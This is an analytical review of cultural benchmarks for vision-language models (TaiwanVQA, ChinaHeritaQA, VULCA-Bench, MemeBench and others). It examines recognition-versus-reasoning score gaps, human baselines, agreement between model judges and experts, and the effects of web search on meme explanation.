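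In a similar test on K-Viscuit, Park and colleagues replaced the photographs with random noise. Accuracy fell sharply on both types of question, so most of the questions depend on the picture. *ChinaHeritaQA* has no text-only baseline. Most of Tanawpamana's knowledge questions come without an image, so a model that can't recognise a church from its photograph can still answer a question that names the church. When De Leon and colleagues asked for a site's location using a photograph instead of its name, every model scored lower, by 7.6 to 24.0 points. A benchmark with images in its knowledge questions will therefore tend to have a larger score gap than one without them, even if both test the same facts.

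On TaiwanVQA, all 12 models still did better on recognition when they answered in free text, judged by GPT-4.1. GPT-4o's gap hardly changed (from 19.8 to 20.2 points), while Gemini-2.5-pro's grew from 8.1 to 15.2. So the multiple-choice format doesn't explain the direction of the gap. For K-Viscuit, Park and colleagues tried free-text answers with only one model, LLaVA-1.6-13B, and 80 questions about food. The model answered 36% correctly, compared with 45% on all the multiple-choice food questions, but Park and colleagues don't give separate results for recognition and knowledge.

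### What counts as recognition

Both categories can also contain very different tasks. In TaiwanVQA, 344 of the 1,000 recognition questions involve reading Chinese text in the photograph, as with the degree certificate. Most models are very good at this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 89.5% on those questions and 66.0% on the other recognition questions, on subjects such as food and landmarks. Leaving out the reading questions reduces its score gap from 28.7 points to 20.6.

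The reasoning category is just as mixed. Hsieh and colleagues told their writers to ask about something beyond the object's identity, such as its quantity, use, relative position or price. They labelled 246 of the questions as basic, meaning answerable directly from the image, and 674 as requiring outside knowledge of Taiwan. GPT-4o scored 68.57% on the basic questions and 68.50% on the others. Since it scored 87.30% on recognition, almost all of the gap between its recognition and reasoning scores is present on questions that need no special cultural knowledge. Other models scored lower on the outside-knowledge questions than on the basic ones, by about 7 points for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 12 for InternVL3-78B, but their scores also dropped considerably between recognition and the basic questions.

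Hsieh and colleagues conclude that cultural reasoning remains a significant challenge for models that are good at recognition. For GPT-4o at least, these numbers don't show that the difficulty is cultural. It could lie in counting, comparing positions or combining several details, which would be just as hard in images that require no cultural knowledge.

### Comparing models with people

*ChinaHeritaQA* is the only one of the five benchmarks with human scores for each question type, which can show whether a type is hard for everyone or only for models. Three college-educated native Chinese speakers answered 50 questions of each type without a search engine. Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest overall score of the models.

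| Question type | Qwen3-VL-8B | People | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the site in a photograph | 95.09% | 76.0% | 19.1 |
| Picking the photograph of a named site | 92.96% | 84.0% | 9.0 |
| Matching a description | 80.72% | 61.9% | 18.8 |
| Dating | 64.42% | 44.7% | 19.7 |
| Historical background | 78.38% | 64.7% | 13.7 |
| Function of the site | 74.16% | 66.7% | 7.5 |
| Use of the buildings | 78.65% | 61.3% | 17.4 |

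The model scores 30.7 points lower on dating questions than on naming questions, and people score 31.3 points lower. Dating is the model's worst question type, but its lead over people is largest there. All three people chose the same period on only 16% of the dating questions. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions are ambiguous, which is plausible because a photograph of a site might not show when its buildings were built.

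Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models are good at visual recognition but struggle with culturally grounded reasoning. The dating scores don't support this, since the people struggled just as much. The questions about a site's function are better evidence, because the model scored 20.9 points lower on them than on naming, while the people scored only 9.3 points lower. But with 50 questions per type, the human gaps have a margin of error of about 18 points, so even this difference could be due to chance. The three people were also project partners and co-authors, not heritage experts or a sample of the public.

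K-Viscuit also has a human baseline, but it combines recognition and knowledge questions. On 50 questions, 20 Korean graduate students averaged 80.2% and 14 Americans averaged 47.0%. The questions were split evenly between the two types, so separate averages would have shown whether recognition is also harder for Koreans or only for the models. TaiwanVQA, Tanawpamana and CultureVerse have no human baseline.

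### What the disagreement says about question writing

The direction of the gap depends heavily on how the questions are written. Recognition questions are harder when the wrong options look like the answer, and easier when they ask for the words on a sign. Knowledge questions are easier when the text describes the object or the wrong options are implausible, and harder when the fact is obscure or the evidence is ambiguous. These choices can reverse the gap without any change in the model, and in these benchmarks they were mostly made separately for each question type.

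TaiwanVQA's gap is still reasonable evidence that its reasoning questions are harder for these models. The gap has the same direction in all 12 models, with and without options, and the text-only results suggest that it would be larger if the questions contained fewer clues. It doesn't establish that culture is what makes the questions harder, and GPT-4o's results on the basic questions suggest that much of the difficulty comes from elsewhere.

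A benchmark could separate these explanations by giving both question types equally tempting wrong options, testing models on both without the image, and having people from the culture answer both. Tanawpamana varies the wrong options, TaiwanVQA includes text-only scores, and ChinaHeritaQA includes human scores, but none of the five benchmarks does all three.

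## Five layers of art criticism scored by a model judge and by experts

VULCA-Bench, the art-criticism benchmark by Yu and colleagues, pairs artworks with expert critiques and divides criticism into five layers: visual perception (L1), technical analysis (L2), cultural symbolism (L3), historical context (L4) and philosophical aesthetics (L5). In a pilot test of five models, a keyword search checked which topics on a culture's list each model's critiques mentioned. It couldn't detect when a critique mentioned the right symbol but got its meaning wrong. The models scored 31 to 40 percentage points higher on L1–L2 than on L3–L5. Yu and colleagues call the keyword measure a coarse diagnostic and leave fuller scoring to a companion study by some of the same researchers.

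In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 294 artworks from six traditions: Chinese, Western, Japanese, Korean, Islamic and Indian. They prompted the models for critiques in Chinese and English that covered all five layers, then scored the resulting 4,405 critiques in three stages.

### Keywords, a judge and a correction

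The first stage consists of four automatic measures. One is the dimension coverage rate, the share of a culture's listed topics that the keyword search finds in a critique. Another compares the critique's vocabulary with the culture's specialist terms. A third is meant to capture depth, and adds up a weight for every layer that the critique mentions:

keyword depth = sum of (layer number / 15) over the layers mentioned

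A critique that mentions only L1 and L2 gets 3/15, or 0.2, while one that mentions only L3, L4 and L5 gets 0.8. The last measure rates the language by the text's length and number of sentences. A text of 2,000 characters in 12 sentences gets 0.8 out of 1, whatever its content.

In the second stage, Claude Opus 4.5 acts as the model judge and gives each critique five scores from 1 to 5. Its listed inputs are the critique, the rubric and an expert's critique of the same artwork. They do not include the image, so the judge can check facts only against what the expert wrote.

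| Score | What the judge rates | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Breadth across the layers | L1–L5 |
| Accuracy | Factual correctness | L1–L5 |
| Depth | Quality of the interpretation | L3–L5 |
| Alignment | Fit with the particular culture | L3–L5 |
| Quality | Coherence of the writing | None |

The third stage, calibration, adjusts the average of the five scores to match human ratings more closely. Experts scored 450 separate critiques on the same rubric, 295 for fitting the adjustment and 155 for testing it.

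### How well the scorers agree

The study compares scorers using the intraclass correlation, which measures whether one scorer could stand in for another. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the critiques rather than disagreement between the scorers. A value of 1 means the scorers gave identical scores, and a value near 0 means they are not interchangeable.

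Unlike an ordinary correlation, the intraclass correlation also falls when one judge is stricter than the other. If one judge gives three critiques 3, 4 and 5, and another gives them 2, 3 and 4, the ordinary correlation is 1 but the intraclass correlation is 0.67.

| Scorers | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Keyword coverage and judged coverage | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | −0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.2 | −0.06 |
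| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet | 0.12 |

Keyword coverage and judged coverage are very different measures despite the shared name, and they can disagree about the same critique. For example, one critique of Shen Zhou's Ming dynasty painting *Farewell at Jingjiang* praises the composition and brushwork in general terms and adds that the "overall artistic conception is profound". "Artistic conception" (*yijing*) is one of the L5 topics for Chinese art, so a keyword search could give credit for the phrase even though it would fit thousands of paintings.

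The judges barely agree with one another either, but the −0.50 between Opus and GPT-5 is doubtful. A difference in strictness can only pull the figure towards zero. It turns negative only if one judge tends to give high scores where the other gives low ones. On these 150 critiques, Opus averaged 3.80 and GPT-5 averaged 3.05. With averages that far apart, a value of −0.50 would require an ordinary correlation of about −0.64 or lower, even if each judge's scores had a standard deviation of a full point. Two capable models using the same rubric are unlikely to disagree that strongly, so the calculation may contain an error. The other three pairs still show very poor agreement.

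Which judge is stricter can also change. When Yu and colleagues compared eight candidate judges, GPT-5 was more lenient than Opus, with an average score of 4.09 against 3.42.

The researchers used only Opus's scores. This avoids averaging scores on incompatible scales, but it doesn't show that Opus is right where the judges differ. Opus was also one of the 15 models, so it graded its own critiques. In a test of self-preference with three other models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL scored their own critiques about a third of a point higher, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored its own about half a point lower. The researchers call the bias negligible, but the average is small only because these differences cancel out.

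Rankings of models are more stable than scores of individual critiques. A Qwen3-VL judge and Opus ranked the five models they both scored in the same order. An average over hundreds of critiques can be reliable even when single scores are not, provided that the judge's errors are not all in the same direction.

### Experts disagree more about interpretation

Two experts independently scored each of 299 critiques. The study measures their agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, with partial credit for near misses. Kappa was 0.54 for coverage and quality, which the study classes as surface features, and 0.35 for depth, alignment and accuracy.

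The annotators who marked the topics in VULCA-Bench's expert critiques agreed much more closely, with a kappa of 0.80 for L1–L2 and 0.72 for L3–L5, but they only had to mark whether a critique covered a topic. Agreeing that a critique discusses spirit resonance is easier than agreeing on how well it does so.

Low agreement between experts limits what any judge can achieve. If two specialists give the same interpretation a 3 and a 4, a judge can't match both. Calibration can't solve this problem. It passes the judge's average score through an S-shaped curve:

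calibrated score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(a × judge's score + b))

The constants a and b were fitted on 295 critiques. On the other 155, the average distance between the judge's score and the human score fell only from 0.454 to 0.446. The curve can correct scores that are generally too high or too low, but it never changes the order of the critiques. Most of the error must therefore come from disagreement about particular critiques, including any disagreement among the experts.

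The judge may not agree with the experts any better than the keyword search does. Keyword coverage has a correlation of 0.53 with the expert scores. Yu and colleagues have reported two very different rank correlations for the judge, 0.45 and 0.756, and it has a clear advantage only if the higher figure is right.

Model judges do better on cultural questions with checkable answers. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), individual judges agreed with human graders on whether a riddle's answer was correct (kappa of 0.79 to 0.81) about as well as the humans agreed with each other. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges reached 88% of the human level of agreement on the quality of answers to cultural questions, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective rubrics. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports particularly weak agreement between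 judges on cultural sensitivity.

A model judge can score open-ended answers very differently from a human. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares a Gemini 2.0 Flash judge with a human annotator on 1,238 answers and finds weighted kappas of 0.11 and 0.10 on two criteria. The annotator's average score was about 0.05 on both, while the judge's was above 0.5. Art criticism is among the more subjective tasks in this range, so the poor agreement in the companion study is not surprising.

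### Does understanding degrade at the higher layers?

Yu and colleagues conclude that cultural understanding degrades from L1–L2 to L3–L5. But their rubric can't measure this directly, because no score covers only L1–L2.

The study's main evidence is that the models differ most on depth and alignment, with standard deviations of 0.56 and 0.48. These figures show which scores separate strong models from weak ones, but they don't measure which tasks are harder. If all 15 models interpreted art equally badly, the standard deviation for depth would be zero, even though understanding would have collapsed at the higher layers. The study's discussion also mentions drops in coverage of up to 30%. The judge doesn't score coverage layer by layer, so those drops presumably come from the keyword search, which the study describes as unreliable.

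Over the 15 models, coverage averages about 4.02, depth 3.59 and accuracy 3.34. Coverage is 0.43 points higher than depth, about 11% of the scoring range. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, coverage is 4.49 and depth 4.38, a difference of 0.11 points, or 3% of the range. The same model had a gap of 31 percentage points in the keyword pilot.

These differences are not directly comparable with the keyword gap, because coverage includes the three higher layers. A critique with one thin sentence on each layer could score well on coverage and badly on depth, even if it described the brushwork as thinly as the symbolism. The averages suggest that models mention all five layers more readily than they interpret a work well, and that the best model does both almost equally well, but they don't show that models see better than they interpret.

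Accuracy, which has the lowest of the three averages, covers all five layers, so a wrong pigment and a wrong dynasty both lower the score. The judge would have to score accuracy separately for each layer to show whether it falls at the higher ones.

Bias in the judge could also produce a difference of 0.43 points. Random errors average out over thousands of critiques, but a tendency to score coverage more leniently than depth would not. Calibration doesn't correct this because it adjusts only the overall score. In the comparison of Opus and GPT-5 on 150 critiques, both gave higher scores for depth than for coverage. Opus averaged 3.91 for depth and 3.27 for coverage, and GPT-5 averaged 3.15 and 2.89. A different selection of critiques or a different scoring prompt might explain this reversal, but it still makes the direction of the difference less certain.

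### What the models could write from the text alone

Each prompt contained the artwork's title, artist and culture as well as the image. One critique that the study presents as a success interprets the small gap between the two hands in Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* as a sign that life has not yet fully awakened. The fresco is so famous that a model could have written this from the title alone.

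Models may not be able to supply such information themselves. In *Towards Artwork Explanation in Large-scale Vision Language Models* (2024), GPT-4-Vision did best at naming 963 artworks from their images, but gave the exact title for only 8.97% of them. Artists seem to be easier to recognise. In *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026), when a model mentioned an artist while describing a painting, it named the right one about 82% of the time. By that study's measure, on average 93% of the evidence for correct names came from the image, compared with 85% for wrong names.

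Giving a model the title and artist probably helps it more with the higher layers than with the lower ones. An artist's name links a painting to a biography, a school and a period, but provides much less information about where the figures stand or how dense the ink is. The gap between perception and interpretation may therefore be smaller than it would be for an unlabelled picture. The label also makes some failures easier to explain, because if a model is told that a painting is by Shen Zhou and still writes generic praise, the reason can't be that it failed to identify the artist.

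This is a realistic test for a museum that wants draft wall labels, since the museum knows the title and artist. To test visual grounding, it still needs a text-only comparison like TaiwanVQA's, with models writing from the same details but without the image.

An earlier study of Chinese painting suggests how much text alone might reveal. Yu, Ruiz-Dolz and Yi (2025), in *A Structured Framework for Evaluating and Enhancing Interpretive Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, collected 163 commentaries by nine art historians on the *Twelve Months*, a series of Qing court paintings by the Italian-born artist Giuseppe Castiglione, and had four models write critiques of the same paintings. A text classifier then estimated, from 0 to 1, how likely each commentary or critique was to be about topics such as symbolism or brushwork.

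| Writer | Symbolism | Historical context | Artistic conception | Brushwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art historians | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Three of the four models scored higher than the art historians on symbolism, and all four scored far higher on brushwork. This doesn't show that the models are better critics, because the prompt told them to discuss brushwork, symbolic meaning and artistic conception, while the historians were writing for catalogues and journals and chose their own emphasis. The historians also scored much lower on technique than on symbolism, which suggests that the scores reflect what they chose to discuss rather than their ability.

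Llama-3.1-8B is a text-only model, so it could not process the images of the paintings. The prompt allowed for written annotations alongside the image, and these may have described what the paintings showed. Its score for artistic conception was still within about 0.01 of the historians' score.

Prompting also strongly affects the scores. Yu and colleagues gave the models background knowledge about Chinese painting and a persona, such as the Song dynasty poet Su Shi or an invented West African textile artist called Mama Zola. Qwen's score for "profound insight" rose from 0.31 to 0.61, compared with 0.40 for the historians. With the Mama Zola persona and the background knowledge, its composite score equalled the historians' average of 9.2 out of 10. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that real understanding is difficult to distinguish from sophisticated pattern matching or role-play.

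### Higher scores for Western art

In the companion study, 13 of the 15 models (11 in another version of the analysis) received higher scores for their critiques of Western art. The effect size is 0.74, or about three quarters of a standard deviation.

Two control analyses support the result. In a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for repeated measurements of the same thing, every non-Western tradition scores below the Western one, by 0.19 points for Chinese art and up to 0.38 for Islamic art, and none of the confidence intervals includes zero. The Western advantage over Chinese art also appears in all five random subsets with equal numbers from each tradition. Chance and unequal sample sizes are therefore unlikely explanations.

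Neither analysis rules out a bias in the judge. On the 150 critiques that GPT-5 also scored, Opus scored critiques of Western art an average of 0.21 points higher than those of Chinese art, whereas GPT-5 gave both an average of 3.02. The difference may therefore come partly from Opus, although Yu and colleagues describe the two results as non-contradictory because GPT-5 didn't favour Chinese art. The 150 critiques are spread over several traditions, so the sample is too small to be conclusive. The experts' scores could provide a better check, because they include 99 critiques of Chinese art and 97 of Western art.

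If the Western advantage is real, it isn't confined to interpretation:

| Score | Chinese art | Western art | Western advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.28 | 3.67 | 0.39 |
| Coverage | 3.94 | 4.25 | 0.31 |
| Depth | 3.58 | 3.86 | 0.28 |
| Alignment | 3.55 | 3.71 | 0.16 |
| Quality | 4.22 | 4.34 | 0.12 |

The advantage is largest for accuracy and coverage, both of which include the perception layers. Coverage exceeds depth by 0.36 points for Chinese art and by 0.39 for Western art. These gaps are almost the same, so the models' critiques of Chinese art are weaker overall, with no sign of a particular weakness in depth. In GD-VCR, the film-scene benchmark, the gap between simple and complex questions did seem to grow outside the West, although the samples were too small to be sure.

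## MemeBench: separating what is seen, named, known and explained

The art-critique study did not score each layer separately. *MemeBench* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives every answer four separate verdicts on whether it describes the picture, names who or what is in it, supplies the background, and explains the joke. The verdicts show which parts fail together in the same answer, as well as which part has the lowest average.

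The benchmark consists of 1,253 internet memes, 768 in Chinese and 485 in English, which the researchers collected between June and December 2025 from Bilibili (a Chinese video platform), Reddit and the meme site ImgFlip. Half are about anime, comics and video games, and the rest draw on films, daily life, public affairs or a mixture of subjects. Together the memes refer to 2,072 characters, works and other entities. Since 87% of these appear in only one meme, knowing a few popular characters helps a model only a little.

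The models receive only the image and a prompt, and they answer in free text. The prompt asks for each of the four parts in turn, so a model is less likely than in an art critique to leave one out simply because its answer focuses on the others.

### One meme, four checklists

One Chinese meme puts the head of an ancient official on the body of a man in a modern suit, who is holding up a golden statuette. The caption reads "Zhuge Liang after returning from Zhou Yu's funeral". An explanation of it has four layers:

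| Layer | What the answer must do | In this meme |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Describe the picture and its text | A bearded man in an ancient Chinese hat and a modern suit, with a statuette; the caption |
| Identity | Name the entities and their sources | Zhuge Liang, from the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*; the Oscar statuette |
| Knowledge | Give the background | Zhuge Liang's display of grief at the funeral of his rival |
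| Reasoning | Explain how the joke works | He faked his grief so well that he deserves an Oscar for best actor |

In *Weeping Dragon, Drunken Phoenix*, the Romance of the Three Kingdoms Podcast's retelling of the episode, the commander Zhou Yu dies after Zhuge Liang outwits him once again. Zhuge Liang smiles at the news, then travels to his rival's altar, officially to mourn but also to look for talented men to recruit. There he reads a eulogy, throws himself on the ground and weeps so hard that Zhou Yu's officers decide the two can't have been enemies.

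One model correctly described an ancient official with an Oscar statuette, but it didn't identify him and took the picture to be about political scheming. It passed Visual and failed the other three layers. The failure is strange because the caption names both men, which also shows that Identity sometimes tests reading instead of recognition. In another meme, about how little memory the Apollo missions had, all three entities on the Identity list are printed on the picture.

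Each layer has between one and four yes-or-no items, and a meme has 12.2 items on average. Two model judges, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.1, check every item. A layer passes only if the answer satisfies all of its items and both judges agree. An explanation is complete only if all four layers pass:

complete = V × I × K × R

Each letter is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so a single failure makes the product 0. Identity is the strictest layer. For example, "Conan Edogawa" passes, but "a boy with glasses" doesn't. Knowledge and Reasoning answers can pass with equivalent wording.

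### Checking the references and the judges

A single annotator wrote the reference explanations for all the memes. To check whether others read the memes the same way, Wang and colleagues had two more people explain 150 of them without seeing the references, and a fourth person compared the new explanations with the references. The references were fully compatible with the new explanations for 124 memes and partly compatible for 23. The researchers revised the three that conflicted. Memes suit this kind of scoring better than Wang Mian's plum blossoms do, because a joke usually has one intended point.

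The original annotator and the fourth person also graded 150 model answers. Kappa was 0.84 between the two people on whether an explanation was complete, and 0.81 between the combined judges and the labels the two people settled on. In the art-critique study, two experts reached only 0.35 on depth, alignment and accuracy. The 0.84 and 0.35 come from different versions of kappa, but the difference is large enough to suggest that people agree much better on whether an answer contains a particular fact than on how deep an interpretation is.

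### Results for 26 models

The table shows nine of the 26 models and the two people who explained the 150 memes. All figures are percentages except the score gap, which is Visual minus Knowledge in percentage points.

| | Visual | Identity | Knowledge | Reasoning | Complete | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (150 memes) | 97.0 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 | 7.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 92.3 | 74.6 | 69.7 | 76.7 | 60.3 | 22.6 |
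| Gemini-3-Flash | 86.0 | 68.7 | 65.5 | 70.3 | 53.7 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.5 | 58.7 | 55.1 | 60.7 | 40.9 | 17.4 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 57.9 | 38.3 | 23.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 58.7 | 37.9 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 52.1 | 34.9 | 31.3 | 35.0 | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 59.2 | 33.3 | 30.2 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 53.2 | 30.6 | 26.1 | 27.3 | 14.5 | 27.1 |
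| LLaVA-OV-8B-RL | 18.8 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 14.6 |

All 26 models score higher on Visual than on Knowledge, by 14.6 to 29.0 points. The weakest model, LLaVA-OV-8B-RL, has the smallest gap, but its Visual score is so low that the gap could not exceed 18.8 points. Claude-Sonnet-5 has the largest gap, though it produces almost exactly as many complete explanations as GPT-5.6-Luna. It scores 7.1 points higher than GPT-5.6-Luna on Visual and only 1.1 points lower on Knowledge, so its gap is larger mainly because it describes pictures better.

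People have a much smaller gap than any of the models, which suggests that the Knowledge checklists are not simply harder for everyone. On ChinaHeritaQA, by contrast, the drop from naming a site to dating it was as large for people as for the best model. But the people tested on MemeBench were two bilingual speakers who already knew online meme culture. Someone who had never heard of Zhuge Liang would presumably describe the suit and the statuette well and fail the rest. The two speakers' scores were also so close to 100% that there was little room for a gap. The comparison shows that the models lack knowledge that insiders have, but it does not show that they are unable to interpret memes.

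Twenty of the 26 models score higher on Reasoning than on Knowledge, although Reasoning ought to be the hardest layer if each one builds on the last. The gap is 7.0 points for both Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude-Opus-5. People also do slightly better on Reasoning.

Scores depend heavily on the subject. Claude-Opus-5 fully explains 70.6% of the memes about public life, but only 23.4% of those about anime, comics and games. The first figure is based on only 68 memes and has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is small compared with the 47-point gap. A general weakness at explaining jokes would probably lower both scores, so it seems more likely that the model has learned more about politics than about anime.

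The gap also depends on the language. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, it is 12.0 points on English memes and 29.3 on Chinese ones. Even models from Chinese companies, such as Kimi-K2.5, produce fewer complete explanations for the Chinese memes. This is partly because 59% of the Chinese memes are about anime, comics and games, compared with 36% of the English ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro's rate of complete explanations is 26.8 points higher for English memes than for Chinese ones overall, but 17.8 points higher among memes about anime, comics and games. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the difference falls from 20.3 points to 6.4.

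The newest models tested include GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Opus-5. Scores for their successors don't seem to have been published, so the figures may understate what current models can do.

### Which layers fail together

Four pass-or-fail verdicts can combine in 16 ways, and all 16 occur. The table lists the most common patterns for three models, with each pattern's share of the model's answers. The last column shows whether the pattern fits the order Visual, Identity, Knowledge, Reasoning.

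| Layers that pass | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude-Sonnet-5 | Fits the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 60.3% | 40.9% | 17.8% | Yes |
| Visual only | 12.1% | 12.9% | 21.9% | Yes |
| None | 3.4% | 15.7% | 30.3% | Yes |
| Visual and Identity | 3.2% | 3.3% | 4.8% | Yes |
| All except Knowledge | 6.5% | 5.3% | 2.7% | No |
| All except Identity | 3.9% | 4.2% | 4.5% | No |
| Visual and Reasoning | 3.6% | 3.7% | 5.3% | No |
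| The other nine patterns | 7.1% | 13.8% | 12.6% | One does |

For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the "Visual only" pattern makes up about 30% of the incomplete explanations. These answers pass on describing the picture but fail on everything else, as in the Zhuge Liang example.

The layers tend to pass or fail together. If Gemini-3.1-Pro's results on the four layers were independent, multiplying its scores would give the expected rate of complete explanations, 37%, but the actual rate is 60.3%. This may be because one layer depends on another, or because some memes are more obscure than others.

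Wang and colleagues report that a median of 13.0% of a model's answers name the right entities but miss some of the background, while 5.2% do the reverse. Their published table of all 16 patterns gives medians of 10.2% and 7.1% instead. Both kinds of failure are common in either set of figures. A model can know that a picture shows Zhuge Liang without knowing which of the many stories about him it needs.

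A model can also supply the background without the name, though it is less obvious how. One meme shows glowing feet and a caption about having nothing to hold on to on a bus. The feet belong to ninja from the anime *Naruto*, who can use an energy called chakra to stick to walls. The Identity layer lists the technique, *Chakela Xifu*. A model could explain what the ninja are doing and why it would help on a bus, but still fail Identity because it didn't name the technique.

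A pattern is non-monotonic if a layer passes after an earlier one has failed. The paper's appendix describes such patterns as ones that "a deterministic V–I–K–R chain would not produce", with Reasoning alone and Knowledge alone as examples. Only five of the 16 patterns fit a chain: none, Visual only, Visual and Identity, all except Reasoning, and all four. According to Wang and colleagues, the other 11 account for between 10.9% and 29.2% of each model's answers. (Their table gives 8.9% to 28.9%.)

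LLaVA-OV-8B-RL has the lowest share, but it fails all four layers on 75% of the memes, and complete failure counts as fitting the order. Its low share therefore doesn't show that its abilities are more neatly ordered. The share for Kimi-K2.5, a far better model, is about 29%.

Some of these patterns must come from grading errors, and others from the way the checklists divide up an explanation. The Apollo meme contrasts the 4 kilobytes of memory that took people to the Moon with a modern computer that has 8 gigabytes and struggles with a browser tab. Its Knowledge annotation includes the fact that 8 gigabytes is now an entry-level amount. An answer could explain the joke perfectly without mentioning this. A strict judge would then pass it on Reasoning but fail it on Knowledge, even though the answer contained all the knowledge the joke requires.

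### Giving the models web search

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the failures. They ran all 26 models under three further conditions and give detailed results for four of them:

- A prompt that asks the model to think aloud, with no new information.
- Ordinary web search. The model notes the text in the image, a visual cue and its guesses at names, and suggests search queries. It then writes its explanation from the image and the search results.
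- Guided web search, which the researchers call KAR. A program first compares the model's notes with a database of about 5,000 cultural entities, taken from the Chinese fan encyclopedia Moegirl and the site KnowYourMeme. It picks up to five close matches and uses them to write extra queries, such as a character's name and source followed by "meme origin".

Both kinds of search allow up to five queries per meme, so the guided version gets better queries but not more of them. The table shows how its scores differ from the original ones, in percentage points.

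| Model | Visual | Identity | Knowledge | Reasoning | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −2.5 | +5.7 | +4.1 | +3.7 | +3.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −0.4 | +6.4 | +5.0 | +4.2 | +6.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | −0.2 | +6.0 | +4.9 | +3.9 | +7.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | −9.0 | +2.1 | +4.7 | +1.4 | +5.2 |

The gains in complete explanations have a margin of error of about 2 points, so they are unlikely to be chance. Ordinary search helped less, raising Knowledge by 2.4 to 3.0 points. A prompt to think aloud made almost no difference to three of these four models and lowered Qwen3-VL's score for complete explanations by 3.1 points. But the original prompt already included an instruction to analyse the image step by step, so this compares two versions of the same technique and doesn't show whether step-by-step prompting helps.

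A score gap alone doesn't show whether a model lacks information or can't use it. But when the same models could look things up, their Knowledge scores on the same memes rose, so at least some of the failures came from missing information. Guided search also did better than ordinary search, which shows that knowing the right name makes the background easier to find. That is how search engines work, but a model may not need a name in the same way when it relies on its own memory.

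Guided search removes only about 14% of Gemini-3.1-Pro's Knowledge failures and 6% of Qwen3-VL's. The remaining failures may occur because the search found nothing useful or because the model had the right page and didn't use it. Giving the models the reference facts directly would separate these cases, but the experiment didn't test this. On K-Viscuit, telling GPT-4o-mini what the picture showed removed about a quarter of its errors.

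The experiment also shows that the gap can shrink because a model gets worse at visual description. Guided search cuts Qwen3-VL's gap from 27.1 points to 13.4, but about two thirds of that reduction comes from a lower Visual score. Looking only at the gap would therefore overstate how much the model's interpretation improved.

Wang and colleagues suspect that web search makes models describe pictures less well because the search results crowd out content from the image. Qwen3-VL may recognize as much as before but mention less of it, since the Visual checklist scores only what appears in the answer. For GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K2.5, the decline is five memes or fewer out of 1,253, and thinking aloud lowered their Visual scores more than guided search did. The evidence for crowding out therefore comes mostly from Qwen3-VL.

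The same caution applies to explanations that search appears to make worse. Guided search turned 26.5% of Gemini-3.1-Pro's failures into complete explanations and 11.5% of its complete explanations into failures. But thinking aloud, which added no new information, changed 16.3% and 10.5% respectively. Much of this change must come from the new wording of the prompt or from chance, since each model explained each meme only once per condition. Running the original prompt twice would have shown how much change to expect from chance alone.

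### Strict scoring

A layer passes only if every item in it passes, so scores may be lower than a reader would expect from the answers. Suppose a model satisfies 90% of items and the items are independent. It will pass 90% of layers with one item, 73% of those with three and 66% of those with four. Scores for layers with different numbers of items are therefore not directly comparable.

This is less of a problem for the gap between Visual and Knowledge than for other comparisons. Visual has at least three items for 99.8% of memes and Knowledge for 88.6%, so Visual is, if anything, at a disadvantage. Identity and Reasoning probably have fewer items on average, which may partly explain why Reasoning scores exceed Knowledge scores.

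The rule can still enlarge the gap. If both layers had three independent items, Gemini-3.1-Pro's scores of 92.3% and 69.7% would correspond to satisfying about 97% of Visual items and 89% of Knowledge items, so a difference of about 9 points per item would appear as a gap of 22.6 points. Items about the same meme are probably not independent, so the true difference per item is likely between 9 and 22.6 points. Wang and colleagues tested a looser rule that accepts three layers out of four, which raises Gemini-3.1-Pro's score from 60.3% to 73.5% and hardly changes the ranking. However, it keeps the strict rule within each layer.

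### Judges from the tested families

Gemini-3.1-Pro turned the annotator's explanations into this benchmark's checklists, is one of its two judges, and has the highest score. Model judges often favour their own answers, even on yes-or-no items. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can verify and found that judges could be over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed item when the answer was their own. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. The preference can extend to related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranking medical answers placed those from their own model family 1.27 positions closer to first than other judges did.

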